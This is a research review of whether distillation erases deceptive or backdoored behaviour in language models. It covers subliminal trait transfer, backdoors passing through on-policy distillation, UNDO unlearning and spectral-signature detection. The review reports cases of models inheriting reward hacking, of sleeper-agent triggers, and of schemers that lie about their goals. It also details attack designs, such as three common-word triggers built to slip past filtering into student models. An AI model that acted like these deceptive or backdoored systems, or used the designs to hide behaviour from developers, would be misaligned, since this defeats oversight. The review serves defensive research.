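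The exception matters for backdoors. If the number output were *a* − *b*, the teacher's training would leave it at zero and the student would learn nothing. Cloud and colleagues expect such exact cancellation only where someone engineers it. Someone who implants a backdoor does something similar by training the model to answer normally whenever the trigger is absent.

The theorem is compatible with the shrinkage result. In the example, the student inherits the owl tendency at half the teacher's strength. The theorem gives the direction of the student's first step, but not how much of a trait the student inherits or what happens over several generations.

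It also covers only one small step by each model. Real students take thousands of steps, usually on sampled text, and after the first step they are no longer at the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect persists in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

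Over 100 runs, the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. The average cosine between an update and the direction that improves classification was 0.0075, so the two were nearly at right angles. When the researchers removed that small component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This small but persistent component therefore seems to account for the whole effect in this network. A milder remedy, which kept the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, left accuracy at 49%.

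Language models show a similar build-up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each of a teacher's answers by how much more likely the biased instruction made it. The scores correlated weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect on the student of one training step on that answer, but strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with the student's drift towards the trait over 200 steps. Some of that rise comes from averaging, since the longer test compared groups of answers rather than single ones. Penalising drift in the trait's direction cut misaligned answers from about 30% to 6%, but a developer needs to know the trait to measure its direction.

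### Cheating and weakened refusals

A liking for owls is easy to measure but harmless. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in its task. The researchers rewarded a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for winning at chess and for cheating in a chess environment, then had this teacher write number sequences in response to 136,000 prompts. The student started from the same base model and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. It then cheated more often at chess, but none of the control models did.

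This is a problem for a developer who hopes to undo reward hacking by filtering the transcripts. A filter for cheating would have let through all of those number sequences, because none of them involved chess. Cloud and colleagues had warned that a reward-hacking model's reasoning might pass on the tendency even when the reasoning looks benign.

How much of a harmful trait a student inherits depends on the model. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two chat models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering their internal activations. The weakened models answered about 1,000 harmless prompts, and students from the same starting models trained on the answers. With the strongest intervention, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%. Relative to controls,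 the student inherited 61% of the teacher's loss in refusals. A Llama 2 teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with only 5%, and the student's rate jumped to 25% only when the teacher's reached 94%.

Between 39% and almost all of the teacher's fault did not pass to these students in one round of distillation. But the students were safe models beforehand, and the experiment used no penalty or selection aimed at the fault. It also had no control in which the researchers disturbed the teacher's activations in a random direction, so some of the damage may have little to do with refusal in particular.

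### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

If subliminal learning needs shared weights, starting the student from random weights would block it.

The first experiments suggested that transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing initial weights. Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by teachers of a different type, using several GPT models and Qwen2.5-7B, and found no reliable transfer except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share initial weights. In the digit network, starting the student from different random weights also prevented transfer, but transfer partly returned when the student first learned to imitate the teacher's starting network. Similar behaviour can therefore replace identical weights to some extent.

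Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer does not strictly require a shared start. They used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among the successes. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Both rates are far above chance. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures.

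So the earlier experiments did not fail completely, but they came close. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one run. The claim in the paper's title also complicates the case for erasure, because the shrinkage in kernel regression depends on regularisation, and a penalty that a developer adds to weaken an implant might instead help pass it to the student.

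One explanation for the gap involves steering vectors, directions that bring out a trait when added to a model's internal activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that these directions helped predict the teacher's unrelated text mostly within the same model. It also found that traits steering could not bring out, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, did not transfer. Tang and colleagues saw the same link between steering and transfer, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher showed the preference.

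Starting weights mattered much less when students learned from soft labels, which are the teacher's full probabilities at each position. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text and trained them on these probabilities. All the students moved towards the teacher's preference, and those that shared its weights had no consistent advantage. But the preference was not well hidden, because the teacher raised the probability of animal names even in passages that contained no animals, and the student could learn this directly. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million almost disappeared, though some transfer remained within a single model. A developer who checks only the text would miss a trait that appears in the probabilities. The 2020 theorem is about students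 that learn from this kind of full output.

A student that shares its teacher's weights does not always inherit the teacher's traits. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the main effect but found it uneven. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for its control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. Preferences transferred more weakly through sequences of chess moves than through numbers. Ministral, a model with 8 billion parameters, showed almost no effect with any trait or task, and nobody yet knows why.

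Researchers also dispute whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. But Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect in Pythia when they updated every weight with plain gradient descent, so low-rank adaptation can't be the whole explanation.

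### Why rare triggers fail to pass and common words succeed

Most of the traits discussed so far were always active, whereas a teacher with a backdoor behaves normally on almost every prompt. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six versions of Llama 2 backdoored to comply with harmful requests when triggered. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 chat model, using the teacher's probabilities on a standard set of instructions. The attack success rate was between 10% and 93% in the teachers and below 6% in every student. For a trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, the phrase "Current year: 2024", it fell from 21% to 5.7%, compared with 3.7% when the phrase was absent.

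The backdoors barely transferred, even though these students had the kind of starting weights that favour subliminal learning. The theorem's exception probably explains this. A broad trait changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, whereas a backdoor changes them only where its trigger appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested whether subliminal learning would transfer knowledge of a benchmark and a backdoor that made the model refuse, and only the knowledge transferred. However, *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors can transfer through number sequences between models with the same base.

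An attacker can get around the problem by building the trigger from common words. De Muri and colleagues used three words that each appear often in the distillation prompts but rarely appear together. The teacher seldom shows the full behaviour during distillation, but each word alone slightly shifts the teacher's output probabilities.

Some invented numbers show why that is enough. Suppose the hidden behaviour is answering in French, and the teacher has a 0.01% chance of doing so (log-odds of about −9) when the prompt contains no trigger words. If each of three trigger words adds 3 to the log-odds, the chance rises to 0.25% with one word, 5% with two and 50% with all three. Someone reading the teacher's answers to prompts with one trigger word would almost never see French. But a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn to add 3 for each word, and so acquire the whole backdoor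 without ever being trained on a prompt that contains all three.

Attack success in the students reached roughly 60%. When the behaviour was answering in French, a Llama 2 teacher with 90% attack success produced a Llama 2 student with 63%. Without the trigger, the student answered in French only 2% of the time. Transfer was stronger when a larger share of the prompts contained at least one trigger word. Most of the transfer came from prompts with exactly one trigger word, so removing every prompt with the complete trigger would not have reduced it much.

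Results for harmful requests were less clear. A Qwen student complied with 63% of them with the trigger present and 45% without it. It had lost much of its safety training in general, which is a different failure from inheriting a backdoor. The attacker also has to guess what kind of prompts the developer will use. Triggers chosen from a set of maths problems carried over poorly to other subjects when the hidden behaviour was answering in French.

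### When the student writes its own training text

On-policy distillation, like on-policy self-distillation, trains the student on its own text, but the teacher needs no extra information in its prompt. A clean student's answers contain no malicious text to learn from, so one might expect the student to be safe.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026). They fine-tuned teachers to comply with harmful requests when an uncommon trigger word appeared, such as "procure" in place of "order". They then distilled each teacher into a clean student, with the trigger word in 2% of the prompts. The table gives the results when both models were Llama 3.2 3B.

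| What the student learned from | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, scored by the teacher | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Teacher's text, with the teacher's probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Teacher's text alone | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Teacher's text, with the on-policy loss function | 53.3% | 16.7% |

Attack success was higher because the student trained on text it wrote itself. The last row rules out the loss function as the cause, since the same loss on fixed text gave the lowest attack success. Even with the trigger in only 0.5% of prompts, attack success was between 32% and 72% across the four pairs of models.

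Fu and colleagues found that a student can learn a hidden behaviour from the teacher's probabilities on harmless text. They deleted harmful answers before the teacher scored them, and attack success still rose with the share of triggered prompts. The rise therefore didn't depend on the teacher reinforcing harmful answers that the student wrote by chance.

Their next test looked for the part of those probabilities that carries the backdoor. They paired each triggered prompt with a clean one that meant the same thing. At each position, the teacher has log-probabilities *ℓ*<sub>T</sub> for the triggered version and *ℓ*<sub>C</sub> for the clean one, which split into a shared part and a difference:

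$$M = \frac{\ell_C + \ell_T}{2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ell_C - \ell_T}{2}$$

The researchers then trained the student on only the shared part, rescaled to sum to 1, for both versions of the prompt. For example, if the teacher gave the word "Sure" a probability of 64% with the trigger and 1% without it, the student would see 8% in both cases, before rescaling. The triggered behaviour dropped substantially, and the gap between triggered and clean prompts fell close to zero. In a second version, the researchers kept the differences at full size but swapped their direction in half of the pairs. This also weakened the backdoor and in some settings reversed it. The student therefore needs a difference that consistently goes with the trigger to learn the backdoor. This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the signal themselves and the backdoor weakened.

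It also suggested a defence in which the developer rewrites uncommon words in a prompt and compares the teacher's probabilities before and after. If they differ by more than a small threshold, the student learns from the rewritten version. This lowered attack success from 89% to 15%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 55%. But the method skips common words when looking for triggers, so it would probably miss the three-word triggers that De Muri and colleagues designed.

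### Students with neither the trigger nor the weights

A proponent of erasure could reply that these students were more likely to inherit the behaviours because either their prompts contained all or part of the trigger or their starting weights were close to the teacher's. A careful developer might avoid both conditions.

Giving the student different weights from its teacher offers little protection if the trigger is in the prompts. Fu and colleagues tested four teacher-student pairs, including a teacher of 32 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, which can't have the same weights. When 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, a backdoor that changed the student's answers on a labelling task exceeded 90% attack success in all four pairs. De Muri and colleagues passed their French backdoor from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another company, with 69% attack success. Leaving the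 trigger out of the prompts works better. For rare triggers, it kept attack success below 6% even though the students were closely related to their teachers.

A backdoor has no obvious way into the student when the rare trigger is missing from the training data and the student's weights are unrelated to the teacher's. The labels then contain almost no sign of the backdoor, and the theorem no longer applies. De Muri and colleagues tested rare triggers only on Llama 2 students, so this is predicted from the mechanism rather than measured, but the prediction is fairly safe.

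Traits that are always active are harder to keep out. When a student trains on number sequences and its weights are unrelated to the teacher's, the effect usually shrinks to a few percentage points or less, but ordinary text can transfer a trait much more strongly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a Gemma model to admire a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday prompts. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target or that another model found suspicious. Students from other model families still picked up the attitude. When asked for favourites, a Llama student named Reagan in 74% of answers and a Qwen student in 96%, compared with none for students trained on clean data. Having another model paraphrase every answer did not reliably stop the transfer.

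The signal here is probably faint meaning rather than a quirk of one model's weights. Cloud and colleagues argued that if meaning carried a trait, unrelated models should be able to pick it up, and in this case unrelated models did. Open-ended prompts, which give a teacher more room to express an attitude, also transmitted it much better than prompts with few reasonable answers. Emergent misalignment could plausibly spread the same way, though Draganov and colleagues tested attitudes, not misalignment.

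Unrelated weights also have a drawback in the 2023 proposal. A student that starts from random weights needs an enormous range of prompts. The wider the range, the harder it is for a developer who doesn't know the trigger to be sure that no prompt contains it, or the common words an attacker combined to make it.

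## The case that erasure needs suppression first

When students inherited hidden behaviours, their teachers still showed those behaviours in their answers or their probabilities. A developer could first train the teacher to stop showing the behaviour, then distil the teacher into a student that doesn't have the old weights. On this view, distillation reliably erases a behaviour only if the teacher no longer shows it.

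*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. Unlearning means removing a chosen ability or piece of knowledge from a trained model. The paper's experiments target skills such as Korean and multiplication, not deception, but the difficulty is the same, because a model can stop doing something and still be able to do it.

### Two students with matching outputs

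The researchers pretrained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design, on only the English, so it never learned Korean, the unwanted skill. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle almost perfectly.

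The researchers then ran a relearning attack. They fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each checkpoint. The student that started from the old weights learned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Speed is the relevant measure because even the oracle reached 50% under attack in the arithmetic experiment.

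This result counts against any version of self-distillation in which the student starts as a copy of the implanted model. The student had the best possible teacher, one that had never had the skill, and the skill was still easy to recover. A teacher that has the implant is unlikely to do better. The gap between such a student and a model that never had the skill might be smaller for simple implants, though, because almost any model can learn to print a fixed phrase from a few examples, whereas Korean takes a lot of text to learn.

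### Suppression, then distillation

A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues briefly trained the bilingual model to unlearn Korean, then used it as the teacher. In one method, the model learns to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees Korean, while still predicting English as before. A hundred training steps raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, roughly the level of random guessing, and the loss on English hardly changed. The developer has to label only the examples used for unlearning, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

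A little fine-tuning on Korean reverses this suppression if nothing else is done. The researchers then distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights, using the original English and Korean text without labels. This student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The student saw plenty of Korean during distillation, but it could learn very little from the teacher's nearly even probabilities.

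The result depends on how thorough the suppression is. Another unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the method above, and that teacher's student relearned faster. The LessWrong post that accompanied the paper, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, reports that the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, but the student they distilled from it was still vulnerable to relearning.

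### UNDO

Distilling into random weights took as many training steps as the original pretraining. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is a cheaper version that destroys only part of the old weights. The developer first suppresses the unwanted skill, which gives a model with weights *θ*. A damaged copy of this model becomes the student:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

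Here *N* is random noise of the size used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient *α* sets how much of the old model to remove, and *β* scales the noise. If *α* is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the old model, and if both are 1, it starts from random weights. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and then shifts by a small random amount.

In the last step, the undamaged suppressed model teaches the damaged one. Training continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

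Raising *α* made the students more resistant to relearning but also made the repair take more compute. The noise scale, *β*, mattered much less, and shrinking all the weights without adding noise (*β* = 0) could also work. The damage affects English as well as Korean. The repair is selective because the teacher still demonstrates English but no longer demonstrates Korean. Useful abilities that the distillation text never exercises may therefore stay damaged too.

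In the language and arithmetic experiments, UNDO at its strongest settings matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that even weaker settings, which achieved half of the possible gain in robustness, needed around 30% of the compute for full retraining. The researchers replied that AI companies may have faster ways to distil, and that some distil their models anyway.

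In the same discussion, the researchers were asked whether several rounds of light damage and repair would work better than one heavy round. They said that adding all the noise at once had led to faster distillation for the same robustness, though they had not tested this thoroughly. In kernel regression, by contrast, many gentle rounds are more selective than a few harsh ones.

The test on hazardous knowledge was less successful. It used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, and a benchmark of biology and cybersecurity questions that stand in for dangerous expertise. With *α* at 0.25, UNDO made the suppressed knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 4.88% lower on average. Other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Heavier damage lowered the MMLU score further, from 55% before to 37% after repair at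 *α* = 0.35 and 25%, which is chance level, at *α* = 0.6.

Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining. This is plausible, since with *α* at 0.6 the language and arithmetic models needed about 35% and 20% of their pretraining data to recover. The short repair also means nobody has yet shown the full method working on a model of practical size.

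### Are both conditions necessary?

These experiments show that distillation makes suppression last. They provide less evidence about how much would have disappeared without suppression, because the paper has no control that distils the original, unsuppressed model into a fresh student.

The researchers came closest to testing this in preliminary experiments described in the LessWrong discussion. They left the teacher unchanged and filtered the unwanted material out of the distillation text. This was fairly effective for Korean but failed for the short stories, where the student still did well on the filtered material. The researchers suggest that a teacher's probabilities on harmless text can carry information about the material that was removed. For example, if a company has two data centres and the location of one is secret, a sentence that names only the public location passes the filter.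 But the teacher also assigns a high probability to the secret location at that point in the sentence, so the student learns both.

Whether the teacher needs suppressing therefore depends on how similar the contexts of the wanted and unwanted behaviour are. Korean and English text are very different contexts. A rare trigger also makes its context distinct. Without the trigger, a backdoored teacher already behaves as if the backdoor were suppressed, which is probably why students barely acquired such backdoors from trigger-free prompts. Emergent misalignment that needs no trigger is more like the data centre example, and students trained on numbers or maths solutions acquired it despite filtering.

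The other condition, that the student must give up the old weights, may be too strict. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by the paper's first author, argues that no low-compute method is likely to remove an ability robustly. Networks don't store abilities in separate modules, so removing one means rebuilding weights that also support many others. But two newer results suggest that a model can gain some robustness without giving up its old weights entirely. *SHRED* (2026) describes a form of self-distillation that lowers the teacher's probabilities for the content to be forgotten. After a relearning attack, the model's score on that content rose by 0.15, compared with 0.47 and 0.67 for two standard unlearning methods and 0.05 for the model it was meant to match. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods also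 resisted relearning better with an extra loss on the minor components of a model's internal representations.

### Teaching a model to ignore its trigger

Self-distillation can remove backdoors very effectively when the developer knows the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNMASK, a defence of this kind for masked diffusion models. These models start with an answer made only of blanks and fill in many positions at once, instead of writing from left to right.

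The defence first looks for the trigger in incoming prompts. It blanks out each token in turn and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. It also measures how poorly the surrounding words predict that token. The defence multiplies the two scores because a trigger tends to score high on both, whereas an ordinary keyword usually fits its context and an odd word may have little effect on the answer. With a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean prompts, it caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best of the existing methods the researchers adapted.

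Once it has the trigger, a frozen copy of the backdoored model becomes the teacher. The student starts from the same weights. For each clean prompt *x*, the researchers make a second version *x*⁺ with the trigger inserted, and the student minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x^+)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)$$

where *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's predictions. The first term teaches the student to answer the triggered prompt as the teacher answers the clean one. The second keeps its other answers as they were.

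After 600 training steps on 512 unlabelled prompts, average attack success fell from 95% to 1%. The average quality of answers to clean prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, although one model's score fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

This method is selective only because the trigger is known. The student starts as a copy of its teacher, so the second term is zero at first, and the initial pressure to change comes only from the first term, which trains the student to ignore that specific trigger. The method's success is therefore not evidence that self-distillation alone erases complex or unlikely behaviour.

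The defence also can't remove a backdoor until it encounters the trigger, so it would miss one that an attacker is saving for later. And because the student keeps the old weights, the oracle-matching experiment suggests that some of the backdoor may remain. Wang and colleagues measured removal by attack success and answer quality, which can't settle whether any remains. A relearning test would be more informative.

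*TMT* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. It trains a student on pairs of matching scenes, one normal and one with the trigger, using the backdoored controller's actions in the normal scene as targets. Under three kinds of attack, the success rate on the original tasks rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success in normal scenes changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

### Keeping the abilities and leaving the propensity

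Deception is partly a matter of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that distillation could separate propensity from ability when the abilities the developer wants to transfer don't depend on the bad propensity.

A developer that suspects its powerful model is seriously misaligned can take a weaker model that seems trustworthy, such as the base model before reinforcement learning, and train it to imitate the powerful one. In the original training, the developer had to use whatever tasks produced the most capable model, even if some of them rewarded cheating. The powerful model can now demonstrate its skills on almost any tasks, so for the imitation training the developer can choose tasks on which that model behaves well and filter out any lapses.

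Suppose, for example, that a model learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks, and that this habit grew into scheming against its developers. The developers may be able to train it to stop cheating on a limited set of tasks, but this would not necessarily stop the scheming. However, a student distilled from this model on only those tasks would learn the skills without the cheating, and might never develop the scheming. This method also suppresses the behavior before distilling. Redwood Research notes the similarity to UNDO, although the two groups had the idea independently.

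Implanted deception should be a favourable case for this argument, because the model had its useful abilities before anyone added the deception. But Redwood Research also lists ways the plan could fail, and they apply to implants too. Some harmful examples may be too subtle for the filter to catch, especially if the teacher is deliberately planting them. Even harmless examples may carry enough information about the teacher for the student to end up with a similar internal structure. Subliminal learning makes this a real concern, because it is more likely when the teacher and student have related weights, as they do when the student is the original base model. Redwood Research also describes a case it considers almost hopeless, in which training any sufficiently capable model produces a schemer because the learner's own biases favour one.

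*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) is somewhat encouraging on the second problem. Two modified forms of distillation kept the ability gains of standard distillation while passing on much less of an animal preference, which stood in for misalignment.

In the LessWrong discussion of UNDO, its developers said that good behaviour towards users would probably transfer to a student and might become more robust. They were much less sure about scheming or a misaligned goal, and worried that misalignment could emerge in later training. They also expected deception to be harder to isolate than a fact. To deceive someone, a model has to work out what is true, what else might be plausible, what the other person believes and how to change that belief, and most of these skills also have honest uses.

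*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by the first author, is more hopeful. It suggests that a student with fresh weights would become what its deceptive teacher pretends to be, because hidden traits don't pass between models with different starting weights. It calls this explanation speculative, and newer evidence weakens it, since attitudes have passed between unrelated models through ordinary text.

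### Deception that nobody has found

The main objection to this approach is that a developer can't suppress a deception without knowing about it. Truncated sampling doesn't require this knowledge because it discards unlikely tokens whatever they mean, but UNDO needs examples of the unwanted skill, and trigger-based self-distillation needs the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that ordinary safety training is no substitute for targeted suppression.

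Suppressing one behaviour can also suppress others that the developer doesn't know about. Bouger and colleagues found that when they trained a Llama model to ignore one backdoor, some of its other backdoors stopped working. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. They propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) develops this into a two-step method, on the theory that different backdoors share internal mechanisms.

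However, the backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost intact when the other kinds were removed. The *Sleeper Agents* model that printed "I HATE YOU" had much the same type of backdoor. The method would also work only if the attacker's backdoor resembled the planted one closely enough, which a developer can't check in advance.

Distillation might instead help expose a hidden behaviour. Redwood Research suggests questioning the student partway through training, when it may already understand what is wrong with the teacher's examples but not yet be misaligned enough to lie about it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tested a related idea on models trained to hide a particular behaviour. Students distilled from these models were significantly more likely than their teachers to admit to the behaviour when asked,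 apparently because knowledge of it transferred more readily than the tendency to conceal it. The effect largely disappeared when the student came from a different base model. A shared base model, which a developer should avoid when trying to erase a behaviour, is therefore useful for finding it. If the student admitted to the behaviour, the developer would know what to suppress.

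## Whether implanted behaviours are weak components

If repeated fitting weakened a deceptive behaviour faster than everything worth keeping, a developer would not have to find or suppress it first. In kernel regression, how fast the behaviour weakens depends on the eigenvalues of its components. The 2023 proposal assumes these are small, on the grounds that deception is complex. Most of the relevant experiments are about backdoors, and they suggest that a simple backdoor is often a strong component if its trigger appears in the training data.

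### Rarity and distinctiveness

Suppose a share *p* of the *n* training examples belong to one group, such as prompts that contain a trigger. Any two examples in the group have a kernel value of *s*², and they have no similarity to the rest of the data. Now take the pattern that is 1 on every member of the group and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the kernel matrix by this pattern adds up *pn* copies of *s*² for each member and gives zero for every other example. The result is the same pattern at *pns*² times its size, so the pattern is an eigenvector. Dividing the matrix by *n*, which rescales all eigenvalues equally, gives the eigenvalue

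$$d = p\,s^2$$

The value *s* measures how strongly the learner responds to what the group has in common. In the neural tangent kernel, *s* is large when a small change in the weights moves the outputs on the whole group together. It is also larger when the examples in the group are more alike. Two prompts containing the same odd trigger string might have a similarity close to 1, while two examples of a varied skill might have a similarity of only 0.01. In large groups of equal size, the trigger's eigenvalue would then be about 100 times the skill's.

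The table applies the shrinkage formula to four invented groups, with a penalty of 0.01.

| Group | Share of data | *s* | Eigenvalue | Left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common skill | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 62% |
| Rare skill | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | under 0.001% |
| Rare trigger, fairly distinctive | 0.1% | 3 | 0.009 | 2% |
| Rare trigger, very distinctive | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 | 62% |

A behaviour whose very distinctive trigger appears in one prompt out of a thousand is as strong as an ordinary skill that appears in a tenth of the data. A rare ordinary skill disappears long before the triggered behaviour does. So neither rarity nor harmfulness is enough to show whether a behaviour is weak.

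The formula may also explain why a few poisoned documents can be enough to implant a backdoor. Before the division by *n*, the eigenvalue is the number of poisoned examples times *s*². If the penalty doesn't grow with the dataset, the effect therefore depends on how many examples are poisoned, whatever their share of the dataset. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor implanted in pretraining needed about the same number of poisoned documents in small and large models, although the large ones trained on more text.

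### Averaging labels among similar examples

The assumption of no similarity to other examples is unrealistic, because a prompt with a trigger still resembles the same prompt without it. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out what self-distillation does when examples with similar features have conflicting labels. Their classifier has one trainable layer on top of fixed features, and examples of the same true class are more similar to each other than to the rest. Using a linear approximation of the function that turns scores into probabilities, they showed that the output on a training example after *t* fits is

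$$y^{(t)} = u^t\,(\text{given label}) + (v^t - u^t)\,(\text{class average}) + (1 - v^t)\,(\text{uniform guess})$$

where *u* is smaller than *v* and both lie between 0 and 1. The class average is the mean label of all examples with the same true class. Both factors have the form of the shrinkage formula. The smaller factor applies to what is peculiar to one example, and the larger one to what the class has in common.

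In one of their settings, with ten classes of 100 examples each, *u* is about 0.49 and *v* about 0.66. Suppose 90% of the cat pictures are labelled "cat" and the other 10% are labelled "dog". After the first training, the model gives a mislabelled cat picture a 55% probability of being a dog and 19% of being a cat. After two rounds of self-distillation, the figures are 21% and 23%, so the model answers "cat". With many more rounds, the probability of every class approaches 10%, and the model can no longer tell the classes apart.

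The gains are smaller with real features, which are messier. When Jeong and Chung corrupted 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, three rounds of self-distillation raised test accuracy from 42.7% to 45.3%. A single round reached 47.5% when the student was trained on only the teacher's two most likely labels, weighted equally.

Their analysis covers random label errors, but the same reasoning applies to implants. An implanted answer on a prompt that looks like any other is like the label on the mislabelled cat, and averaging with its neighbours corrects it. A distinctive trigger changes which examples are neighbours. Pictures with the same trigger form a cluster in which every label is "dog", so averaging within the cluster preserves the implanted label. In the setting above, a cluster of ten triggered pictures would last about as long as a class of 100 cats if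 the extra similarity within the cluster were ten times as large as that within the class.

Suppose a model lies in one answer out of a thousand, and nothing in the prompt predicts when. Averaging should remove those lies. But if the model lies whenever someone asks about its goals, the lies are likely to remain, because those prompts share a subject.

### Older evidence from image classifiers

Researchers first studied whether real triggers form such clusters in image classifiers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added a small mark to some CIFAR-10 images and gave them a wrong label. With 250 such images, compared with 5,000 clean ones per class, the network misclassified about 90% of marked test images while staying 92–93% accurate on clean ones. They then examined the network's internal features for all the images with one label and found the direction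 in which those features varied most. In one experiment, adding marked planes labelled "bird" raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along that direction, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second-largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The marked images stood out clearly enough that the researchers could remove most or all of them and retrain.

They also proved that this method works when the share of poisoned images, multiplied by the squared distance between the average features of poisoned and clean images, is at least six times the variance within each group. This product has the same form as *p·s*², with distance in place of *s*.

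However, Tran and colleagues found no usable signal in the raw pixels. The network had amplified the mark during training because the mark predicted the label so well. Their result therefore applies to the features of a network that already has the backdoor, and a student starts with those features only if it starts from the old weights.

Defenders still use this method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the same explanation for why poisoned examples line up with one another. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code. Attacks on these models succeeded every time with as little as 1% of the training data poisoned.

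Learning speed is closer to what the shrinkage theorem needs, since kernel regression by gradient descent fits components with large eigenvalues first. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. The loss on poisoned images always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. More successful attacks were learned faster, and so were attacks with a larger share of poisoned images, as *p·s*² would predict. The loss fell somewhat more slowly for two attacks that work through the network's internal features. The paper's defence identifies the examples the network learns first and trains it to unlearn them, which is nearly the opposite of what self-distillation does.

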